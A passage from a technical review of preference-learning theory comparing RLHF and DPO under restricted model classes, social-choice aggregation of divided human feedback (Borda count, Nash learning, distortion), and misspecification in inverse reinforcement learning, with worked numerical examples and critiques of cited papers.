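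When only the reward class is restricted, RLHF's reward model learns the same value for all three responses, so the second stage has nothing to optimise. DPO has no separate reward model and finds the optimum. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF always does at least as well as DPO when only the policy class is too small, and never does better when only the reward class is too small.

If the reward and policy classes are both too small but can express the same rewards, two-stage RLHF and direct preference optimisation perform equally well on every problem, because they fit the same candidate rewards to the same comparisons.

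If the classes differ, either method can win. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the true rewards are (1, 1, 0) and $\beta = 0.1$. The reward class contains only (0.1, −0.1, 0), which ranks one of the two best responses last. DPO's class also contains a constant reward, which DPO learns because it fits the comparisons better. RLHF still scores higher (0.729 against 0.667), because its bad reward happens to raise the total probability of the two good responses from 67% to 76%. Shi and colleagues say that the gap between the methods reflects the quality of the rewards they learn, but in this example the reward that fits the comparisons worse gives the better policy.

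Some of the differences are also tiny. In another example, a richer reward class makes RLHF worse than DPO by about 0.000005. The propositions establish only that one score is strictly higher, not how much higher.

### What online DPO changes

*Online DPO* collects new comparisons between responses sampled using the current policy. It cannot fix the problem when only the policy class is too small. Shi and colleagues use a sampler called PILAF, which over-represents pairs whose outcome the current policy predicts confidently. In the example with rewards (12, 12, 0), online DPO with this sampler still settles on the reference policy and scores 8.00.

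Online DPO, with responses drawn from the current policy, can help when both classes are too small. If the rewards are (24, 12, 0) and the restrictions stay the same, the reference policy scores 12.0, and both RLHF and ordinary DPO score 15.6. Online DPO reaches 20.3, the best score in the class. As the policy favours the first response more, fewer comparisons involve the second and third. The restricted class gets those comparisons wrong, which had been lowering the policy's score.

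The score of 15.6 is for an RLHF reward model trained once, on responses from the reference policy. Shi and colleagues note that online data can also improve RLHF's reward model, so I would not read this result as a general advantage of DPO over RLHF.

### Which class is likely to be too small?

Reward models are often smaller than the policies they train. Shi and colleagues cite the example of a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with 175 billion, which suggests that the reward class is the weaker one. But the policy also has a harder target. A reward model only has to score finished responses, whereas the optimal policy has to take account, at every token, of how the response might continue. For an unfinished response $y_{\le t}$, the quantity it needs is

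$$q^*(x, y_{\le t}) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}\,\big|\,y_{\le t}\big],$$

where the average is over the reference policy's ways of finishing it. A simple reward can make this function complicated, because it mixes the reward with the reference policy's behaviour.

DPO can also need more data than two-stage RLHF when no model class is too small. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task with $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error is of order $k\log d/n$ for the reward model and $d/n$ for DPO's implied reward. They cite evidence that 4.2% to 7.5% of features matter in practice. With 4,000 features, that would make DPO's squared error about 1.6 to 2.9 times the reward model's, ignoring constants.

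A further limitation is that the advantage is proved only for a method that has to search over sets of features. The lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, or 16 million comparisons here. At that sample size, the bound for the computationally efficient way of fitting the reward model is $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is larger than $d/n$.

Shi and colleagues also tested their predictions on GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, using prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. An existing harmlessness model served as the true reward. They trained on 10,000 prompts, evaluated on 2,000, and ran everything with three random seeds. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. They compared RLHF with online DPO:

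| Condition | Which did better |
|---|---|
| Both strong | RLHF, once the rewards were scaled up |
| Weak policy | RLHF |
| Weak reward model | Online DPO |
| Both weak | Online DPO |

The first row used reward scales of 0.4, 1 and 4. The theory predicts this pattern because the online DPO objective only approximates the RLHF objective, and the error grows with the range of rewards. The researchers attribute RLHF's worse performance in the last row to the reward model being the weaker of the two. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward models outperformed DPO's implied rewards as the data became scarcer.

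These experiments support the predicted directions but can't confirm that the theorems' conditions hold, since nobody knows whether the fully trained GPT-2 could express the optimal policy.

### DPO as a weighted projection

Gopalan and colleagues look more closely at a policy class that is too small. Let $n_{x,y,y'}$ be the number of times the dataset compares $y$ with $y'$ for prompt $x$, and $P_r$ the choice probabilities that a reward $r$ predicts. With unlimited data in those proportions, DPO's implied reward is

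$$\arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}_\Pi}\; \sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{r^*}(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\|\,P_r(y \succ y' \mid x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{R}_\Pi$ is the set of implied rewards. This is the KL-nearest candidate again, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it.

The first section gave the learned rewards for the three-response example, where the true rewards are (1, 2, 0) and the learner can only represent $(\alpha, -\alpha, 0)$. The policies have probabilities proportional to $(e^\theta, e^{-\theta}, 1)$, and the reference policy is uniform ($\theta = 0$). An implied reward of $(\alpha, -\alpha, 0)$ corresponds to $\theta = \alpha/\beta$, so the learned reward's effect on the policy depends on $\beta$.

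If almost all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, $\alpha$ is close to 1. At $\beta = 10$ this gives $\theta = 0.1$ and an average true reward of

$$\frac{e^{0.1} + 2e^{-0.1}}{e^{0.1} + e^{-0.1} + 1} = \frac{2.915}{3.010} = 0.968.$$

The reference policy averages 1. Training has reduced the probability of the best response from 33.3% to 30.1% and raised that of the second best to 36.7%. Other datasets, with the same people and the same policies, lead to different results:

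| Comparisons | $\alpha$ | Average true reward | With the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only first against third | 1 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Only first against second | −0.5 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Only second against third | −2 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| All pairs equally often | −0.43 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

In the fourth row, DPO ranks the best response first but exaggerates its advantage, so the policy moves further from the reference than the extra reward justifies.

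The uniform reference policy gives every response a probability of 1/3, so no policy can make any response more than three times as likely as the reference does. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that good coverage by the reference policy is not enough for DPO to succeed. But their example depends on a dataset that underrepresents some pairs. If both responses were sampled from the reference policy, as Shi and colleagues assume, all three pairs would appear equally often and DPO would improve on the reference.

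### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable offset $\delta(x,y)$ to the implied reward of each response, so that the learner can explain the comparisons without distorting the policy. The offsets have to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] = 0,$$

where the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters. For small movements away from the reference policy, adding such an offset to the reward does not change which policy in the class is best.

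In the three-response example, the condition requires the first two offsets to be equal. The true rewards then split into two parts:

$$(1, 2, 0) = (-0.5,\, 0.5,\, 0) + (1.5,\, 1.5,\, 0).$$

The first part is an implied reward that the policy class can express, and the second is an allowed offset. AuxDPO therefore learns $\alpha = -0.5$, which at $\beta = 10$ gives almost exactly the policy that RLHF would choose with the true reward. Learning this value still requires comparisons that link all three responses. If people compared only the first and third, offsets could fit their choices equally well for any $\alpha$.

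The guarantee also requires a large $\beta$. In a simulation where the three pairs were compared 5, 5 and 50 times, DPO's policy had an average reward of 0.90 and AuxDPO's had 1.20. When each pair was compared 10 times, the averages were 1.17 and 1.20. The reported values of $\theta$ match $\beta = 1$, where the best penalised policy in the class has $\theta$ close to −1 and an average reward of 1.42, so AuxDPO moved only about half as far as it should have.

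Gopalan and colleagues also trained language models with AuxDPO, DPO and two DPO variants, IPO and DPOP. For Llama 3.1 8B, the accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, was:

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

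UltraFeedback is a general preference dataset, so the first column tests transfer to a different task. Training on it with DPO made the model worse on some subjects, such as law (23.6%, down from 27.3%). AuxDPO's gains are large, but the comparison does not include two-stage RLHF, whose performance AuxDPO is meant to match.

It is also unclear whether the theory explains these gains. UltraFeedback has about 340,000 comparisons, so there are about 680,000 offsets, each multiplying a gradient vector with 8 billion entries. Unless those vectors are linearly dependent, the condition holds exactly on this dataset only if every offset is zero. The version for large models instead penalises violations of the condition, one batch at a time, and adds a small reward for non-zero offsets, so it does not learn quite what the theorem describes.

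### When can RLHF lower the average reward?

Gopalan and colleagues write that under two-stage RLHF "the average reward can never decrease", and add later that this assumes an accurate reward model. The result holds because the reference policy is in the policy class and has a KL penalty of zero, so the policy that maximises the penalised objective must have an average reward at least as high as the reference policy's.

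If the reward model is off by up to $\varepsilon$ everywhere, then by the same argument the average true reward can fall by at most $2\varepsilon$. If the model is badly wrong, the fall can be large. Suppose RLHF's reward model can also represent only $(\alpha, -\alpha, 0)$, and the comparisons are again between the first and third responses. By Shi and colleagues' result on matching classes, RLHF then returns the same policy as DPO, and the average reward falls to 0.968.

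So the two papers are consistent. RLHF is more robust to a small policy class if its reward model is good, because its $2\varepsilon$ bound is relative to the best policy in the class, however small the class is. With DPO, shrinking the policy class can also increase $\varepsilon$. DPO is more robust to a small reward class because it does not use one.

### From the error of the class to the error of the fit

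Shi and colleagues bound each method's loss by its largest error in the learned reward difference between any two responses. The RLHF bound has an extra term if the policy class cannot express the best policy for the learned reward. DPO has a sharper bound because its policy is always the Gibbs policy for its implied reward. If that reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward everywhere, up to a constant for each prompt, the loss is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$, as in the section on pointwise error.

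Neither paper bounds how wrong the learned reward can be when the class contains a close approximation to the true reward. A variation on the three-response example shows that it can be very wrong. Let the true rewards be (−0.01, 1, 0), and let the learner represent only rewards of the form $(0.01s, s, 0)$. The best candidate is within 0.02 of the truth everywhere. If all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, the fit gives $s = -1$ and ranks the best response last. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number in both places reduces the approximation error, but the best response is still ranked last, so a small approximation error does not by itself guarantee a good learned reward. If 1% of the comparisons are instead between the second and third responses, $s$ is about 0.97 and the problem nearly disappears.

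If the data cover every pair, we can bound the fitted reward's error. Suppose each pair makes up at least a share $w$ of the comparisons, all true and candidate reward differences lie between −1 and 1, and some candidate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward everywhere. That candidate's average KL divergence from the true choice probabilities is at most $\varepsilon^2/2$, and the fitted reward's is no larger. The fitted reward's divergence on any one pair is therefore at most $\varepsilon^2/(2w)$. By Pinsker's inequality, its predicted choice probability is off by at most $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt w)$, so its reward difference is off by at most about $2.5\,\varepsilon/\sqrt w$.

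This guarantee is amplified and applies to both RLHF's reward model and DPO's implied reward. With three pairs compared equally often, the multiple is about 4.4. For a language model, the number of possible responses makes $w$ so small that the bound is vacuous.

More recent bounds for DPO do include a term for the restricted class. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) analyses a pessimistic variant and adds a policy approximation error, which is zero if the class contains the optimal policy. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds DPO's *excess logistic risk*, the amount by which its average loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor.

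They convert this into a bound on the policy's accuracy, meaning how often it shifts probability toward the response people prefer. If the excess risk is $\Delta$, accuracy is within $\sqrt{2\Delta}$ of the best possible. An excess risk of 0.01 allows a gap of up to 14 percentage points, and guaranteeing a gap of at most one point requires an excess risk of 0.00005 or less. Accuracy is measured on pairs from the comparison data, so high accuracy does not guarantee that the policy's own responses are better.

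Wills and colleagues also distinguish error caused by a limited network from error that remains however large the network is. Under any scoring rule, the predicted log odds must sum to zero around a cycle of three responses (first against second, second against third, third against first). If people's choices violate this constraint, no reward model or DPO policy can reproduce them exactly.

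## What do preference-learning guarantees mean when no single reward function fits the feedback?

Suppose 51% of users gain 1 from response $x$ and nothing from response $y$, while the other 49% gain 100 from $y$ and nothing from $x$. If everyone compares the two responses without error, $x$ wins 51% of the comparisons, although its average benefit is 0.51 and $y$'s is 49.

A Bradley–Terry reward model fits these choices perfectly by scoring $x$ higher by 0.04, since $\sigma(0.04) = 0.51$. More comparisons from the same population would not expose the error, even if the reward class contains every possible function, including the average benefit. The error is in the behavioural model, which treats a divided population as one person who chooses noisily. RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$ lowers the average benefit from 24.8 to 20.0 when the reference policy splits evenly between the responses. With $\beta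 = 0.01$, the average benefit falls to 1.4.

### What the fitted reward measures

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. In the example, the hidden context is the group a user belongs to, but it can also be the instructions an annotator received or the day of the week.

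They prove that, with unlimited data, an unrestricted reward class and uniformly chosen pairs, the learned reward ranks responses by their *Borda count*. This is the average probability that a random person prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative $z$:

$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each response's reward is zero, which means that

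$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \mathrm{BC}(y).$$

The left side increases with $r(y)$, so a higher Borda count goes with a higher reward. The identity appears in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments.

The Borda count depends on which alternatives are in the pool. Suppose 60% of people get a utility of 1 from $x$ and almost nothing from $y$, and the other 40% get 1 from $y$ and nothing from $x$. The pool also contains a paraphrase of $y$ that everyone likes slightly less than $y$.

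| | $x$ | $y$ | Paraphrase of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Fitted reward | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

Without the paraphrase, $x$ would have the higher reward. Adding it puts $y$ first because $y$ easily wins comparisons against its own copy, even though the majority prefers $x$ to $y$ and $x$ has the higher average utility. Language models often produce near-duplicates. One repair gives less weight to responses that have many close neighbours, but it requires choosing a measure of distance between responses.

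Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking does match average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for each. They also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the average-utility ranking from noise-free comparisons. The opening example shows why. If the second group gained 1 from $y$ instead of 100, every comparison would come out the same, but $x$ would have the higher average utility.

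Numerical ratings would avoid this problem, since least squares converges to the average rating. But they would give more influence to people who have extreme preferences or who exaggerate.

### Learning a spread of rewards

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, *distributional preference learning*, gives each response a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. One version uses a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and predicts that a person will prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability

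$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y) - \mu(y')}{\sqrt{\tau(y)^2 + \tau(y')^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over a grid of possible rewards.

They tested both on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the models did not see which criterion applied. In the normal version, the response text accounted for 89% of the variation in reward when the model was trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77% when it was trained on the harmlessness data alone, and 53% when it was trained on both. The drop shows that the method can detect hidden context.

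Ranking responses by the first percentile of their reward distribution also made the models more cautious. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. The grid version preferred it 32.1% of the time when ranking by the mean and 13.4% when ranking by the first percentile. The grid version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

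This does not recover average utility. In the opening example, the normal version must give $x$ the higher mean, whatever the standard deviations, because $x$ wins more than half the time. More information about each person can help. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes results showing that, for linear models under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator instead of one are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population.

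### When the reward class is also restricted

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by *axioms*, properties that a reasonable rule should have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to reward learning. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of responses, and some reward function in the model class can produce that ranking, the learned reward function produces it too.

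With unrestricted rewards, Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies the first axiom, because a unanimously preferred response has the higher Borda count, but it can violate the second, as in the paraphrase example. Ge and colleagues prove that it can violate both with linear rewards, even if every annotator ranks every response.

A version of their construction has three responses, A, B and C, with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Two-thirds of the annotators weight the features by (1, 1) and rank the responses A, B, C. The others weight them by (−1, 0) and rank the responses C, B, A. The best fit has weights of about (0.47, 0), so the second feature doesn't affect the fitted reward.

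Now we add a near-copy of each response. The copies of A and B are 0.01 lower on the first feature, and the copy of C is at (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups score the copy of C 0.01 above C, but the new fit scores it about 0.004 below C.

In this example, each annotator's reward function is linear and therefore in the class. Their average, which has weights (1/3, 2/3) and ranks the copy of C correctly, is also in the class. A realizability assumption about any of these functions would be true. Even with unlimited data, however, the fit recovers none of them, because the choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry rule for any one of them.

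Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to limits on the size of the weights. When annotators disagree, the loss penalises large reward differences in either direction, which keeps the weights small. Comparisons between very different responses, or along common directions, then have the most influence on how the fit distributes those weights. The two responses in the unanimous pair above are so similar that ranking them wrongly barely increases the loss.

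Using a larger class of reward functions does not generally remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy construct violations of Pareto optimality for polynomials of any fixed degree and for one-hidden-layer networks of any fixed width of at least two. Changing the data can help with linear rewards. Under suitable assumptions, they recover Pareto optimality when the comparisons have equal lengths and point equally often in every direction of feature space, but majority consistency can still fail.

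Ge and colleagues also give a rule that satisfies both axioms. It allows only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the responses that such a ranking can put first, it picks the one that wins the most majority contests, then fills each later place the same way. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an implementable algorithm that violates the two axioms less often than linear Bradley–Terry fitting does.

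### A policy that no other policy beats

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank three responses $x, y, z$, a third rank them $y, z, x$, and a third rank them $z, x, y$. Then $x$ beats $y$, $y$ beats $z$ and $z$ beats $x$, each by two to one. The best-fitting rewards are all equal, so the model predicts a 50–50 split on every pair when the true split is 67–33.

The alternative is to drop the reward function and look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy:

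$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi') \ge \tfrac12 \quad\text{for all } \pi'.$$

Such a policy is called a *von Neumann winner*, or a maximal lottery in social choice theory. It always exists if the policy may choose at random. In the cycle, it chooses each response with probability one third. If one response beats every other by a majority, it always chooses that response. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains a language model towards this target, usually with a KL penalty.

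In the example with the paraphrase, the von Neumann winner is $x$, so Nash learning corrects the reward model's mistake. In the opening example, the von Neumann winner is also $x$, but choosing it forgoes 99% of the available benefit. A majority of people prefer $x$, but welfare also depends on how much each person gains.

### How much welfare can be lost?

The loss in the opening example is so large partly because the users make no mistakes. If each of them followed the Bradley–Terry rule with their own rewards, their error rates would reflect how strongly they feel. The first group, who care little, would choose $x$ only 73% of the time, and the second would almost always choose $y$, so $y$ would win 63% of the comparisons.

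Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how far this helps. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user with utilities $u$ prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(s\,(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$. A larger $s$ means less noise. The *distortion* of a method is the worst case, over all populations, of

$$\frac{\text{average utility of the best allowed policy}}{\text{average utility of the learned policy}}.$$

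The learner can use any policy at each prompt, so a restricted class plays no part here.

For Nash learning the distortion is at most

$$D(s) = \frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}.$$

The proof bounds the logistic curve by straight lines. For utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma\big(s(u-v)\big) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; s\,(L u - \ell v), \qquad L = \tfrac14,\quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(s)-\frac12}{s}.$$

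$L$ is the curve's slope at zero, and $\ell$ is its average slope between 0 and $s$. Let $u$ be a user's utility for a response from the learned policy and $v$ their utility for one from the best policy. Averaged over users and responses, the left side is at least zero because the learned policy wins at least half of these comparisons. So the best policy's average utility is at most $L/\ell = D(s)$ times the learned policy's.

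No method can guarantee lower distortion than Nash learning from one comparison per user. The proof uses a population in which a small minority has utility 1 for one response and the majority has a tiny utility for each of the others. With the right group sizes, every pair of responses splits 50–50, so the data don't show which response is better.

RLHF and DPO have the same distortion in this setting. Without a KL limit, it is at most $D(s)^2$, and for large $s$ at least about $s$, or twice that of Nash learning:

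| $s$ | Chance that a user picks a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Nash learning | RLHF and DPO, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

A limit on the KL divergence leaves the bound for Nash learning unchanged, but it can make RLHF exponentially worse as $s$ grows. For example, let $s = 10$ and suppose one in 5,000 users has utility 1 for B and 0 for A and C, while the rest have utilities of 0.1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. Annotators see C a million times as often as A or B, so nearly all the comparisons that determine the rewards of A and B are against C. A beats C in 0.0223% of their comparisons and B beats C in 0.0245%, so B gets a higher reward than A.

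If the reference policy almost never produces C and splits evenly between A and B, a KL limit of $\ln 2$ effectively restricts the trained policy to A and B. RLHF chooses B, which has an average utility of 0.0002, even though A's is 500 times higher.

This example works only if the comparisons come from a very different distribution than the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two distributions match. If the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded even at a fixed $s$.

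Serving different users different responses can avoid much of the loss. In the opening example, a system that knew each user's group could give everyone their favourite. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the bound $D(s)$ to every group in a list of overlapping groups simultaneously, measuring each group's distortion against its own best fixed policy. If a group's members share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, their distortion approaches 1. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the method's distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

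### What learning an unbeaten policy assumes

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows how to find a von Neumann winner when a system acts over many steps. The paper uses a game in which two players each act in their own copy of the environment without seeing the other's. A person then compares the two episodes, and the first player's payoff is the probability that the person prefers the first player's episode. An equilibrium strategy for either player is a von Neumann winner in the original problem.

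If people judge only the final states, each player can run an existing algorithm for environments where rewards may change from one episode to the next. The winner of each comparison gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets 0. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, this takes on the order of $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to get within $\varepsilon$ of a von Neumann winner. The method does not fit a preference model, so none has to be realizable, but it needs a small number of states. For large environments with a linear structure in $d$ features, the number of comparisons is on the order of $d^7H^{14}/\varepsilon^7$. With ten features, ten steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is $10^{28}$, ignoring constants.

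When people judge whole episodes, Wang and colleagues do fit a preference model, and assume that the class contains the true one. The same assumption appears in Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, which studies Nash learning with a KL penalty. In each round, their learner compares a response from its current policy with one from the reference policy, refits the preference model, and moves to the equilibrium for that model, without any bonus for uncertainty. With $\eta = 1/\beta$, the total regret over $T$ rounds is of order

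$$e^{\eta}\, d\,\log(NT/\delta)$$

for $N$ candidate preference models with eluder dimension $d$. Earlier bounds for general preferences grew like $\sqrt T$. The factor $e^\eta$ is about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

So these methods drop the assumption that a reward function explains the comparisons, but usually replace it with realizability of a preference model. If the model is wrong, part of the guarantee survives. Suppose the learned win probabilities $\hat P$ are within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones for every pair, and $\hat\pi$ is the von Neumann winner under $\hat P$. Then for any policy $\pi'$,

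$$P(\hat\pi \succ \pi') \;\ge\; \hat P(\hat\pi \succ \pi') - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \tfrac12 - \varepsilon.$$

This guarantee degrades gracefully, with a multiple of 1. If each user also follows the Bradley–Terry rule, it and the straight-line bound together imply that average utility is at least $1/D(s)$ times the best possible, minus $4\varepsilon/s$. At $s = 4.6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the subtracted term is 0.043.

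If the model is accurate only on average, over pairs of responses drawn independently from the data, the error $\varepsilon$ can grow to $C_{\hat\pi}\,C_{\pi'}\,\varepsilon$. The two coverage coefficients are multiplied here, whereas they are added in the bound for a learned reward. If both are 100, an average error of 0.0001 makes the bound vacuous.

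## Can a reward be recovered when the model of human behaviour is wrong?

People's ordinary behaviour reveals something about what they want, even when nobody asks them to compare options. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) tries to infer their reward function from this behaviour. The learner observes someone's policy in a Markov decision process with unknown rewards and looks for a reward function that would explain the policy. The usual setting has no fixed horizon and discounts rewards by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ per step.

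Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs a behavioural model, which the learner inverts to infer a reward from a policy. Skalse and Abate (2023) identify three common models in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards.

- An *optimal* person only takes actions with the highest $Q^*$.
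- A *Boltzmann-rational* person takes action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{b\,Q^*(s,a)}$. The temperature parameter $b$ sets how reliably they choose better actions. Bradley–Terry is the case of a single choice between two options with $b = 1$.
- A *maximum causal entropy* person maximises reward plus $\alpha$ times the entropy (randomness) of their own choices.

Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy can make quite different predictions. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while option B leads to a choice among three further options, each with a reward of 0.9. With $b = \alpha = 1$ and no discounting, a Boltzmann-rational person picks B 48% of the time. A maximum causal entropy person picks B 73% of the time, because that model also favours options that leave more room for randomness in later choices.

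### Rewards that behaviour cannot distinguish

Some reward functions are indistinguishable even with the right behavioural model. *Potential shaping* picks any function $\Phi$ of the state and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along any path, the extra terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, so they change every policy's total reward from that state by the same amount. *Redistribution over next states* raises the reward for one outcome of an action and lowers it for another, while keeping the action's average reward the same. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

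Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other. Under the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, shaping and redistribution are the only changes that leave behaviour the same. A learner that has the right model and sees the exact policy can therefore recover the ranking. Under the optimality model it can recover less, because two reward functions can share a best policy and rank the others differently.

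To measure errors in a learned reward, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use the *STARC distance*. It replaces each reward function with the smallest one that shaping and redistribution can produce from it, rescales the results to length one, and takes half the distance between them. If the angle between the two is $\theta$, the distance is $\sin(\theta/2)$. It is 0 for the same ranking of policies, 0.5 at 60 degrees, 0.71 at right angles and 1 for the opposite ranking. (The paper describes 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, which does not match its own formula.)

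A small STARC distance between reward functions is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. A small ordinary distance is neither necessary nor sufficient, since $R$ and $1000R$ are far apart but rank policies identically, while $0.001R$ and $-0.001R$ are close together but rank them in opposite orders.

### Which errors a behavioural model tolerates

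Suppose the learner assumes a model $f$ but the person follows a different model $g$. If the true reward is $R^*$, the learner observes $g(R^*)$ and settles on some $R_h$ with $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$. Skalse and Abate call $f$ *$\varepsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$* if four conditions hold:

1. If $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are at most $\varepsilon$ apart.
2. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are at most $\varepsilon$ apart.
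3. Every policy that $g$ can produce, $f$ can produce too.
4. $f$ and $g$ are different.

The first condition matters most. The second requires the learner to do well when its model is right, and the third ensures that it never sees behaviour its model rules out.

If the assumed model $f$ is the Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy model, it is $\varepsilon$-robust to a person's actual behaviour $g$ if and only if $g(R) = f(t(R))$ for some function $t$ that moves no reward by more than $\varepsilon$. The person must act as the model predicts for a reward close to their own. The optimality model is not robust to any error when $\varepsilon$ is small, because rewards that are more than $\varepsilon$ apart can produce the same optimal behaviour.

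An error in the temperature passes this test. If the person is noisier than the learner assumes, the learner infers smaller rewards but the same ranking. The same is true of an error in $\alpha$ in the maximum causal entropy model. The scale still matters if a developer then trains a policy with a KL penalty, because halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

The 2023 paper also proves that a learner using the Boltzmann model identifies the optimal policies whenever the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the person is more careful in some states than in others, the learner may rank policies incorrectly but will still identify the best ones.

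### Small changes in behaviour

Skalse and Abate prove that a continuous behavioural model, such as the Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy model, can always predict nearly the right policy and still lead to a reward that is far from the true one. However small the permitted difference between predicted and actual behaviour, the inferred reward can rank policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

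In a single choice between two actions, with $b = 1$, the model predicts that a person who prefers the first by 0.01 will choose it 50.25% of the time. If they actually choose it 49.75% of the time, the prediction is off by only half a percentage point, but the learner concludes that they prefer the second action. The STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards is then 1.

Setting a minimum size for the reward function does not solve the problem of tiny rewards, because adding the same large shaping term to two tiny, opposite rewards makes both large without affecting behaviour.

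### The discount factor and the dynamics

The optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models all fail if the discount factor is even slightly wrong. Suppose the learner assumes $\gamma_1$ and the person discounts at $\gamma_2$. The learner cannot tell $R$ from $R$ plus $k$ times a shaping term at $\gamma_1$, and that extra reward splits into two parts:

$$k\big(\gamma_1\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big) = k\big(\gamma_2\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big) + k(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\,\Phi(s').$$

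The first part on the right is shaping at $\gamma_2$, which makes no difference to someone who discounts at $\gamma_2$. The second part is a real reward for reaching $s'$. With $k = 10{,}000$ and discount factors of 0.96 and 0.95, it equals $100\,\Phi(s')$, which can easily outweigh everything in $R$. If the discount factors are closer together, a larger $k$ produces the same reward.

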